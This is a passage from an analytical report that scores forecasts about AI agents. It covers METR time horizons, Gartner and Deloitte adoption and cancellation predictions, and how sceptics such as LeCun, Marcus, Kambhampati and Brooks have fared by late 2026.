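When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she decided that her January forecast was much too conservative, and in March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Astra is 1.3 doublings short of that. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months since September, the best model at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours. Her March forecast may therefore be closer than her January one, but it looks a little too high. Her guess also applied only if anyone could measure such long tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues confirm that measuring AI's capabilities is getting harder.

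In the same post, Cotra suggested that horizons might stop mattering beyond a few weeks. Teams routinely split a six-month project into smaller jobs, though they can't usefully split a one-hour bug fix. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour jobs, some of them might divide a large project into jobs of that size and assign them to other agents, which might let them complete projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, in which case a forecast based on agents reaching a one-year horizon would give too late a date.

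The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have been too cautious. Its median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours by May. At the current pace, the horizon would grow from 3.1 to 3.4 hours in about two weeks. Astra's 80% horizon is probably between 8 and 13 hours, judging from its 50% horizon and the usual ratio between the two. That would be two to four times the panel's median.

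If METR is right, forecasts of AI's effect on research also look too low. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times in November. If a speed-up that large occurred, the forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. But if METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times is right, AI's contribution was about 1.3 times. Greenblatt would then have been roughly correct, and the low probability the AI Futures model gave to 1.7 would not count against it.

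Assessments of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, vary with what is measured. Greenblatt judged that real systems in October 2025 were about four months behind it. Lifland and colleagues now say that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of it. Naam says that it overestimated the length of real research tasks by more than a hundredfold. All three could be right, because AI might be helping researchers a great deal while still failing at long tasks when it works alone. The AI Futures Project also moved its own dates away from 2027 before returning to that year in November.

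### Errors about tests and errors about the world

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI agents' test results. The panel's forecast of time horizons and Cotra's January forecast were both too low, and METR's original date for a one-month horizon now looks too late. Cotra's March forecast is the main exception so far.

Forecasts of what agents would do in practice have more often been too optimistic. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted that agents would handle much longer tasks at work than they do. Greenblatt did better in autumn 2025 by expecting slower progress than Anthropic did, although METR's study suggests he may have been too pessimistic.

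The differences between tests and real work, covered in the previous section, probably explain much of this. A test score rising faster than expected doesn't mean forecasters should bring forward their date for real work by the same amount. In METR's results, the best 50% time horizon has grown about eightfold since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still contributed to research mainly as an assistant.

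METR's study of Anthropic falls between the two categories. The claim that AI speeds up research is about the world, but the evidence the public can check is mostly a rise in benchmark scores. Anthropic's researchers may be working several times as fast. But if the extra work mainly makes models better at the kinds of tasks in the index, it will do less to bring forward the date when anyone can leave an agent unsupervised.

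## What did industry analysts predict about companies' use of agents?

Research and consulting firms have forecast what companies will do with agents, including how many will adopt them and how many will give them up. Gartner, which sells technology research and advice, has published the most of these forecasts. Gartner (2025) predicted in June that companies would cancel over 40% of their "agentic AI" projects (those that use agents), and made two other predictions for 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) published a forecast about business software whose target date has now arrived. Gartner (2026) predicted in May that many companies would take autonomy away from agents already in use. The consulting firm Deloitte made a forecast in late 2024.

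| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, late 2024 | 25% of enterprises using generative AI will "deploy AI agents" | 2025 | Met if pilots count, otherwise borderline |
| Deloitte, late 2024 | The same share grows to 50% | 2027 | Not due |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | End of 2027 | Not due |
| Gartner, June 2025 | "At least 15% of day-to-day work decisions will be made autonomously", up from 0% in 2024 | 2028 | Not due |
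| Gartner, June 2025 | "33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI", up from less than 1% in 2024 | 2028 | Not due |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications "integrated with task-specific AI agents", up from less than 5% | End of 2026 | Due, but hard to score |
| Gartner, May 2026 | 40% of enterprises "will demote or decommission autonomous AI agents" | 2027 | Not due |

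None of these forecasts includes a probability, and several give only a year as the deadline. An analyst at Gartner's Japanese branch repeated the company's cancellation forecast in August 2026 with the same number, deadline and reasons, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

### The forecasts that have come due

Deloitte's press release forecasts companies "deploying" agents in 2025. But in TrendWatching's *Autonomous allies for all?*, the same forecast is that a quarter of US companies that use generative AI will launch "pilots or proofs of concept". A single small internal trial would count under that wording.

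Deloitte's prediction came true easily if pilots count. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), compares surveys from 2025 and 2026 and shows that more than a third of companies were at least piloting agents in mid-2025. Whether the prediction came true without counting pilots depends on the survey. McKinsey found that 27% of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and about 22% of smaller ones, had moved beyond pilots and were "scaling" agents. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that only 17% of organisations had deployed any. Deloitte's prediction covered only companies that use generative AI, and limiting the surveys to those companies would raise all these shares a little.

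In November 2025, Deloitte (2025) said the market for agents could reach $45 billion in 2030, but only if companies and their suppliers coordinate the agents properly. This forecast is harder to prove wrong than Deloitte's earlier one, because poor coordination could explain a smaller market.

Gartner's forecast for the end of 2026 is harder to score, partly because Gartner changed it. Gartner (2025) originally predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would have task-specific agents by 2026. Ten days later it updated the announcement. The headline figure is still 40%, but further down it is now "up to 40%", which any lower figure would also satisfy. Gartner relabelled its forecast of $450 billion in yearly revenue from agents by 2035 as a "best case scenario". It also dropped a sentence about agents handling complex incidents "without human involvement", which was the closest the announcement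 came to predicting unsupervised work.

The August forecast is also hard to reconcile with the one from June. In June, Gartner expected agents in 33% of business applications by 2028, but within about two months it expected them in 40% by the end of 2026. Both announcements quote the same analyst, Anushree Verma. Gartner may have been using a stricter definition in June, but a task-specific agent is presumably a kind of agentic AI, so if the August forecast is right, the June one was far too low.

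Checking Gartner's 40% forecast would require a list of business applications and a test for whether each one contains an agent. Gartner doesn't seem to have published either. The choice of list matters because large vendors such as Salesforce and Oracle have invested billions in agents, as Cyprus Mail reports, and small vendors can't. An application would also count toward the 40% even if nobody used its agent, for example if a shop's accounting software gained one in an update and the bookkeeper never switched it on.

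### Agent washing

Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding an existing product as an agent without giving it much ability to act. The product might be a chatbot, an AI assistant, or robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed sequence of steps. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of vendors claiming to sell agents sold real ones.

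The announcement doesn't list the 130 or the criteria they met, so outsiders can't repeat the count. It also isn't obvious what counts as an agent. A chatbot that answers delivery questions from a script isn't an agent, but one that looks up an order, checks the refund policy and sends the money back probably is, although a customer might not notice the difference.

Agent washing can inflate counts of both adoption and cancellation. Suppose the shop buys the scripted chatbot under the name "delivery agent" and drops it six months later. A survey taken during those six months would probably count the shop as using agents, and the shop would later report a cancelled agent project. Verma also said that many projects sold as agentic didn't need an agent. A company that cancels such a project because a simple script does the job has probably made a good decision.

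### What counts as a cancelled project?

Gartner published its cancellation forecast with a poll of 3,412 attendees of a January 2025 webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% hadn't invested, and the other 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll measured investment, so it can't support any cancellation rate, including the 40% Gartner forecast. Gartner may have better evidence in the report it sells to clients, but the public announcement contains no count of cancelled projects.

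The forecast doesn't define "project", and whether it comes true could depend on the definition. An engineer might count a week of testing an agent as a project, while her company might count only work that has a separate budget. If most experiments are short and unsuccessful, counting them would raise the cancellation rate.

It's also unclear which projects belong in the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies start 100 agent projects in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027, and cancel half of each year's projects the following year. By the end of 2027, they will have cancelled 50 projects from 2025 and 100 from 2026. The cancellation rate would be 50% for projects started in 2025, but only 21% for all 700. Gartner's forecast would be right by the first measure and wrong by the second, even though companies would eventually cancel half of the 700.

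"Cancelled" is vague too. A company might pause a project, merge it with another, or keep the agent but make an employee approve everything it does. The last would matter a great deal to a forecast of unsupervised work, but most companies wouldn't call it a cancellation.

Gartner attributed the cancellations it expected to rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. An agent could do its job perfectly and still cost more than it saves, so the cancellation rate is weak evidence of whether agents are reliable enough to work alone.

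### Is 40% a lot?

A 40% cancellation rate would be high compared with ordinary software projects. In 1994 the Standish Group, an IT research firm, reported that companies abandoned 31% of software projects before completion, though researchers have criticised its methods. Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru surveyed IT departments in 2005 and 2007 and found cancellation rates of about 16% and 12%.

But Verma described most agent projects as early experiments or proofs of concept, which companies run to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. It is therefore fairer to compare them with other AI trials. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in 2025 that the average company scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before they reached production. If agent projects are mostly trials, Gartner's forecast implies that they will go about as well as AI trials usually do.

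Gartner also estimated the success rate for AI as a whole. It surveyed 2,002 chief information officers and technology executives between May and July 2026, and put the chance that an AI use case succeeds at one in five, according to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026). If agent projects succeeded at the same rate and companies cancelled every unsuccessful one, 80% would be cancelled. A cancellation rate of 40% would mean that half the unsuccessful projects continued.

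That is quite believable, because few companies have decided in advance when to stop. Only 31% of the CIOs had guidelines for when a pilot shouldn't go into production, and 17% had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in use. Companies with these guidelines were more than twice as likely to be in the group Gartner rated most successful with AI. The guidelines may not be the cause, since well-run companies probably do many things better. Still, a low cancellation rate could mean that companies are bad at ending projects.

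### How many companies use agents?

Survey results on adoption vary widely with the respondents and the definition of use. Gartner (2025) surveyed IT leaders at companies with at least 250 employees. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), who wrote the previous year's McKinsey report, used a much looser definition that included companies that were only experimenting.

| Survey | What counted | Share |
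|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | Piloting, deploying or having deployed some kind of agent | 75% |
| Singla and colleagues, mid-2025 | At least experimenting with agents | 62% |
| Gartner, 2026 edition of its CIO survey | Having deployed agents | 17% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026, revenue of $1 billion or more | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026, smaller companies | Same | 22% |

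McKinsey asked companies the same question twice, a year apart. Among large companies, the share scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%, while among smaller ones it hardly changed. The share of large companies with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from companies that had already been trying agents and were now using them more widely.

Even those companies often use agents in only one or two business functions. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function, and IT had the highest share.

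McKinsey's surveys don't show a matching rise in profits. In 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had added any amount to their company's earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39% the year before. The question covers all AI, not only agents, but a large benefit from agents ought to have raised the percentage. Running costs are one possible explanation, since about a fifth of respondents said they were limiting their use of AI. Another is timing, because a company that began scaling agents in early 2026 may not have seen the results by May.

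The respondents were also poor at predicting changes at their own companies. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The error was about the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. Of the respondents, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

McKinsey's sample heavily overrepresents large companies. More than a third of the respondents McKinsey classifies by size work at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and very few businesses are that large. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of employers represents ordinary firms better because it includes businesses of every size. But its headline adoption rate counts any use of AI, so a café owner who writes menus with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs agents.

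### Why high adoption and high cancellation can both come true

Companies could cancel many agent projects without reducing adoption, because Gartner's cancellation forecast counts projects and adoption surveys count companies. If 100 companies each start five agent projects and cancel two, they cancel 40% of their projects, but all 100 still use agents. If each project instead had an independent 40% chance of cancellation, a company would lose all five about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

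Companies are also starting projects much faster than they could cancel them. The average number of AI use cases per organisation rose by 400% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Gartner analyst Alicia Mullery in IT Brew's *Few CIOs seeing transformational value from AI investments* (2026). At that rate, a company with 10 use cases in 2024 would have had 50 in 2025, and would still have 30 if it then dropped 40% of them.

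Companies seem to keep pursuing AI even when its results disappoint them. Gartner (2025) reported in October that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting or had implemented agents. Of those with agents in pilots or production, 45% said that vendors' agents fell short of what the vendors had promised. A year later, ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* reported Gartner's finding that only 3% of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted from AI, while 85% planned to spend more. In spring 2026, Gartner surveyed 203 chief executives and other senior executives, and 52% picked "aggressively deploying AI agents as employees" as a way to get returns from AI sooner.

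Gartner can sell advice both to companies that are afraid of wasting money on agents, as in June 2025, and to those that are afraid of falling behind. In August 2025, it told software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents. Its financial interest doesn't make its forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence behind them.

### How much of this is unsupervised?

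Gartner sorts agents into four autonomy levels. At level 1 the agent only reads and summarises, at level 2 it recommends actions, at level 3 it acts after a person approves each action, and at level 4 it acts within set limits while people review exceptions and logs. A company would count as an adopter at any of these levels, but its agent would work unsupervised only at level 4.

In Gartner's mid-2025 survey of IT leaders, 75% were at least piloting some kind of agent, but only 15% were even considering agents that need no human oversight. Gartner's 2026 Hype Cycle lists fully autonomous agents as not ready for most business uses.

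Gartner's forecast that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 is the only 2025 forecast in the table directly about autonomy. Nobody keeps a count of decisions at work, and Gartner's wording can reasonably be read in more than one way. Suppose ten office workers each make 100 decisions a day, and their company adds an agent that sorts 180 customer emails a day into folders. The agent now makes 180 of the office's 1,180 daily decisions, or just over 15%, without having authority over anything important. If only decisions that would otherwise need a manager's approval count, the agent's share is zero.

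The May 2026 forecast is better, because a company would notice a demotion. Gartner expects 40% of enterprises to demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance weaknesses they discover only after something has gone wrong. As Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that companies will switch off 40% of their agents. Exame also cites a Gartner projection that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. If such a company moved one agent from level 4 back to level 3, the company would presumably count toward the 40%.

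The forecast also implies that unsupervised work will first increase sharply. For 40% of enterprises to demote autonomous agents, at least that many would need to have deployed them. In Gartner's CIO survey, only 17% had deployed agents of any kind. Gartner may have meant 40% of the enterprises that use autonomous agents, which would be a much smaller number of companies, but the forecast doesn't state that limit.

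## How have the sceptics' predictions held up?

Gartner expects many companies to trust agents and then regret it. Other forecasters doubted that agents would earn that trust in the first place.

A sceptic might doubt that agents can do a task, that they can do it reliably, or that doing it will change the economy much. Evidence against one of these doubts often has no bearing on the other two.

### Do errors build up until long work fails?

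Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years, made the best-known technical argument against long outputs. He applied the compounding formula from the section on reliability to tokens, the fragments of words that a language model writes one after another. On a slide from July, LeCun (2023) gave each token a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, so the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. He concluded that such models were "doomed" and the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun (2024) repeated the argument the following January, and he made it again in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He accepted that training could make *e* smaller but thought it could never remove the problem.

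If the error rate *e* is 1% per token, the formula predicts that half of all answers go wrong within a short paragraph. But GPT-6 Astra now completes about half of the tasks that take a person a working week. If one of those runs takes 500,000 tokens, *e* would have to be about one in 720,000 for the formula to give a 50% success rate. LeCun never gave a minimum for *e*, so the formula could still be true, but long outputs aren't bound to fail if *e* can fall that low.

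The improvement didn't take a major redesign. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four additions if it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason first, managed more than 100. Both models write one token at a time, the feature LeCun blamed.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but questions his assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. He proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which an agent can recover. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of recovering. However long it works, it will be on track about 91% of the time (0.10 / 0.11). Without recovery, it would almost certainly be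 off track after 1,000 steps. Miranda doesn't report any results from the comparison he proposes.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge the idea that every token matters equally. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens depended on distant context, and argue that success on a long text depends mainly on these "key" tokens. The table applies their model with a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors on the rest:

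| Assumption about key tokens | Fully correct at 1,000 tokens | Fully correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token is key, as in LeCun's formula | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 9% are key at any length | 40% | 0.01% |
| Their number grows with the square root of the length | 40% | 6% |
| Their number stops growing at 90 | 40% | 40% |

In the second row, long outputs still fail almost every time. Their rebuttal therefore holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis and nobody has yet measured directly. It may be less true of an agent's work than of an essay, since a week of programming probably involves more important decisions than a day of it.

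LeCun's prediction that long outputs would fail without a redesign was wrong. The weaker claim that models succeed less often as tasks get longer is true, but METR's data show the same for people.

LeCun's July 2023 slides also list using tools "such as search engines, calculators, database queries" among the things language models are not good for. Agents now do most of their work through such tools, so that claim has failed as a forecast. An attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), record his "bold prediction" that this type of model had a very short shelf life, apparently five years, which would end in 2028. In the same notes, he expects software engineering to be "revolutionized", which looks right.

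In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown that almost no agentic systems could predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, 2026). This claim is too vague to score without a test, because a coding agent that runs a program to check its change could finish the job whether it expected the result or was just trying things.

### Can a language model plan without a checker?

In the 2024 position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest plans for an outside program to verify. The verifier has to be "sound", meaning it never approves a bad plan. A program that checks a staff rota for overlapping shifts can be sound because the rule is exact. If the rota breaks the rule, the program rejects it and the model can try again.

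The first half of the claim is hard to reconcile with week-long tasks, which an agent could hardly finish without planning. Kambhampati could reply that the agent isn't working by itself. It runs its code, reads the error messages and revises its approach, so other software is constantly checking its plan.

That reply has some force, but an agent's usual checks are much weaker than the ones he had in mind. Tests for a payment form can pass a fix that breaks on an untested address, and the agent often writes those tests itself. If models can complete long jobs with such unreliable checks, they must be contributing more than guesses for a perfect verifier to sort through. The first half of the claim has failed if "planning" is meant in the everyday sense. Agents' results can't settle whether it holds for models with no outside feedback, because agents always get feedback.

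Kambhampati's claim that outside checkers help models has held up well. Agents have improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where software can check their work. No such checker exists for designing evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed ones useful. Companies also use checkers to score models' attempts during reinforcement learning, and this training might help a model plan better even without a checker. If so, Kambhampati was wrong to expect that models would always need one while they work.

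### Were agents reliable in 2025?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, publishes predictions every year. In Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, he made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. These are the ones most relevant to agents:

| Prediction for 2025 | His confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases" | High | Held |
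| No system will solve more than four of the hard tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher | High | Held, by his own count |
| AI will replace less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5% | High | Held; even by mid-2026 only 14% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce |
| Companies will be tentative about using AI widely in production | Medium | Mostly held; 27% of large companies were scaling agents, usually in one or two functions |

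A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, including the one about agents. If "high confidence" meant about 90%, he should have expected one or two misses, so he was well calibrated by his own scoring. Some of the predictions were easy, though, such as the one that copyright lawsuits would continue.

The prediction about agents was slightly harder to make, because Altman had suggested that they might join the workforce in 2025. The computer scientist Newport agrees in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they fell short. No agents comparable to the coding agents appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

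Still, Marcus's prediction was vague. He gave no success rate below which an agent is "far from reliable", and the rate a business needs depends on what its failures cost. His exception for "very narrow use cases" is also vague, but it doesn't cover coding, which made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. If coding agents were already reliable in 2025, his prediction failed in the market that mattered most. Andrej Karpathy, who uses them heavily, thought they weren't reliable.

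For 2026, Marcus made no prediction about agents' reliability, so nobody can say whether his most successful claim would have survived another year. His list does include these:

- **There will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027.** This has held for 2026 on any demanding definition. Even the AI Futures Project, one of the most aggressive forecasters, gives the most general of its AGI milestones only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.
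- **People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble.** He also wrote that valuations might rise before they fell, which means that almost no result in 2026 could have proved him wrong. Anthropic went public during the year, which doesn't suggest that investors had lost interest.
- **Work on new approaches, such as world models, will "escalate".** A single new laboratory or a few more papers might count.

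He also predicted that his predictions would be less accurate than the year before's, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

Marcus's least reliable predictions have been about money. He admits he was "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round.

Marcus's bet with Brundage depends on what AI can do by the end of 2027. Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 85.5% chance of winning, according to an October 2025 copy of *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*. Coding agents improved that winter, so that figure may now be too high.

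### Karpathy's decade and the following December

In October 2025 Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He meant agents that a company could employ much as it would an intern. He thought the agents of the time weren't good enough for that, partly because they couldn't keep learning on the job, and that fixing their weaknesses would take about ten years.

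By January, Karpathy was programming mostly in English. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", and credited better models that could keep going through long tasks. His example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent had built in 30 minutes from a plain-English description. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

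METR's measurements show no corresponding sudden jump. The best 50% time horizon rose by about half between August and November 2025, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, roughly in line with the trend. But a gradual improvement can cause a sudden change in how people work. An engineer who can write a piece of code in an hour won't use an agent if fixing its code takes her 70 minutes, but she might use it for everything once fixing it takes 50.

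The ten-year forecast isn't due until about 2035, and the events of December didn't refute it. An agent that can build a dashboard may still be unable to do a whole job. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on 65% of the research tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. However, Karpathy's change of mind is a reason to give the forecast less weight. He had based it largely on the problems he saw in the agents of October 2025, and within three months he thought some of those problems had become much smaller.

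Karpathy's later comments are also stronger evidence of his trust in agents than of their reliability. Dubach quotes him in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* as saying that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent, and that he trusted it more and more. The agent may have made no mistakes, or he may have stopped looking closely enough to notice them.

### Will better controls matter more than better models?

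In March 2025, Rodney Brooks, whose record on driverless cars is in an earlier section, made a prediction about language models that runs until 2036. He predicted that the models worth deploying will be able to explain which data led to their outputs, and that companies will surround them with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in". He expected the competition to be over those mechanisms.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote, citing coding assistants as an example, that "more training doesn't make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does." Tests and permission settings do make coding agents safer to use, as he would expect. But Karpathy credited the improvement in December mainly to the models themselves. Both can matter, and Brooks's prediction doesn't include a way to measure which mattered more.

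He also counts the links in Google's Gemini answers as progress on explanation. A link lets a reader check a claim, but it doesn't show which of the model's training data produced it. If a link is enough to count as an explanation, this part of the prediction will come true easily.

Brooks credits himself with having foreseen language models in general terms. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he says that language models were that thing. He was right that a breakthrough was coming, and his timing was excellent, but he was wrong that it would go beyond deep learning. Language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as networks with many more layers than the earlier ones.

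One of his predictions was too hopeful, which is unusual for a sceptic. In 2018 he expected a conversational agent that could track long-term context to be in use by 2025. In January 2026 he marked himself "too optimistic", because language models still needed another form of memory, and probably continuous updating, to behave like a coherent companion. An agent working for a company for months would need something similar.

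### Slow spread is a different prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to change their work around it are separate stages, and the last is slow. They expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their main prediction doesn't require weak models, though people often group them with the sceptics above.

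A longer time horizon on METR's chart is not evidence against the sceptics' predictions of slow adoption. Even if an agent could complete month-long tasks in 2027, a hospital could still take 15 years to reorganise around it.

The evidence so far fits the sceptics' view, though it covers only a short time. More large companies are scaling agents, but McKinsey's surveys show that few are scaling them in any given business function and that earnings haven't risen to match. AI companies have adopted agents much faster, but they are the easiest case, since their staff build the agents and have few old systems to replace.

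Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be weakened if the share of companies scaling agents in a typical function rose from 12% at most to more than half within two or three years, and earnings rose too. It would also be weakened if banks and hospitals routinely let agents move money or change prescriptions without a person's approval soon after the agents became capable of it. It would be especially damaged if new companies built around agents took most of an industry's customers before the established ones could reorganise, because it relies on how long existing organisations take to change.

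If none of this has happened by 2030, their forecast will look better, but "decades" will still leave a long time to wait.

### The scores

| Claim | Date | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | | | |
| LeCun: long outputs are "doomed" without a major redesign | 2023, repeated to 2025 | Models that write one token at a time complete about half of week-long tasks | Failed |
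| LeCun: language models are not good at using tools | 2023 | Agents work mainly through tools | Failed |
| LeCun: such models have a shelf life of about five years | 2023 | Leading agents still use them | Not yet due |
| Kambhampati: language models cannot plan by themselves | 2024 | Agents complete long jobs, with imperfect feedback from software | Failed in the everyday sense; otherwise too vague |
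| Kambhampati: they can help to plan alongside outside checkers | 2024 | Agents improved most where software can check the work | Held |
| Brooks: a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025 | 2018 | Brooks marked himself too optimistic | Failed |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | For 2026 | None by a demanding definition | Not yet due |
| Karpathy: useful agent "employees" will take about a decade | October 2025 | Coding agents improved markedly within three months | Not yet due |
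| **Reliability** | | | |
| Marcus: agents "far from reliable" in 2025 | For 2025 | Karpathy and Newport largely agreed | Held |
| Brooks: controls around the models will be what companies compete on | March 2025 | Both controls and models improved | Not yet due |
| **Economic effect** | | | |
| Marcus: companies tentative about production use in 2025 | For 2025 | Few companies used agents widely | Held |
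| Marcus: 2025 was the peak of the bubble | For 2026 | Anthropic went public | Too vague |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI spreads over decades | April 2025 | Adoption rose quickly but stayed shallow | Not yet due |

The sceptics did worst when they claimed that the way language models work would always prevent them from doing something. They did better when they predicted that products would be unreliable or that companies would be slow to use them. There are too few claims here to draw firm conclusions from the totals, and those that held up were mostly about a single year.

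### Restated claims and the wrong evidence

In his recent talks, LeCun comes close to replacing a failed claim with a harder one and carrying on as if he had been right. At a conference in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that language models could pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. He had already complained in 2023 that models didn't understand the physical world, and listed help with writing code among their strengths, so it would be unfair to say he invented this objection to escape the earlier ones. But someone who heard only the 2026 talk wouldn't know that he had once listed using tools among their weaknesses.

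He also changed his formula. The September 2025 version added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the one on the January 2024 slide. The addition makes the mathematics more accurate but undermines the conclusion, because Sinha and colleagues had already found that errors in long runs aren't independent.

Brooks is more open about changing his tests. He had declined to mark himself wrong about Waymo's San Francisco service because its cars can call on remote staff. But in July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he relaxed his definition so that such taxis would count toward his prediction about 50 cities, which made it easier to prove him wrong. He states both decisions, so readers can disagree with either.

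The same question will come up with agents. Suppose a sceptic predicts that no agent will run a shop's website unsupervised by 2028, and in 2028 an agent runs one with an engineer on call. He could reasonably say that the engineer is supervising it, but only if his prediction counted that kind of help as supervision.

Enthusiasts make a different mistake when they use a test result to rebut a claim about dependable work. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is good evidence against LeCun's prediction that long outputs would fail, but poor evidence against Marcus, because an agent that fails half the time at that length is unreliable by almost anyone's standard. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would be better evidence about reliability, and it supports Marcus.

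The claim sometimes gets stronger as people repeat it. Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically work" but added that there were "a number of asterisks". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* said that agents had "become reliable". Karpathy's example was one of his own projects, which took an agent half an hour. Showing that agents were reliable would require counting how often their unreviewed work later needed fixing, across many projects, including those nobody posted about.

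## Will capability or willingness to delegate set the pace?

An agent can work unsupervised only if it does the job dependably and somebody lets it. Forecasters disagree about which condition will take longer to meet.

Some think agents aren't reliable enough yet, and that people will stop checking them once they are. If so, a good forecast of reliability is also a good forecast of unsupervised work. Others think agents can already do more than people let them, so the pace depends on trust, habit, law and who pays for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption largely for reasons like these. Developers and governments may also hold agents back because they consider autonomy dangerous.

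| What sets the pace | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Capability | People delegate more soon after each improvement, and little ability goes unused |
| Willingness | Agents could do a lot that nobody lets them do, and people delegate more as they get used to an agent, even if it hasn't improved |
| Deliberate restraint | Developers or governments take permissions away while agents get more capable |

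Insufficient reliability can be mistaken for unwillingness to delegate. Suppose a company reviews every fix from an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, but skipping review is worthwhile only above 99%. The company is right to keep reviewing because the agent isn't reliable enough. Willingness becomes the limit only if the company still reviews every fix after the agent has passed 99%.

### How much freedom do Claude's users give it?

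The best evidence that people hold agents back comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own customers. The company examined 998,481 randomly chosen actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records rather than a human reviewer doing so, which means the accuracy of the categories depends on Claude's judgement.

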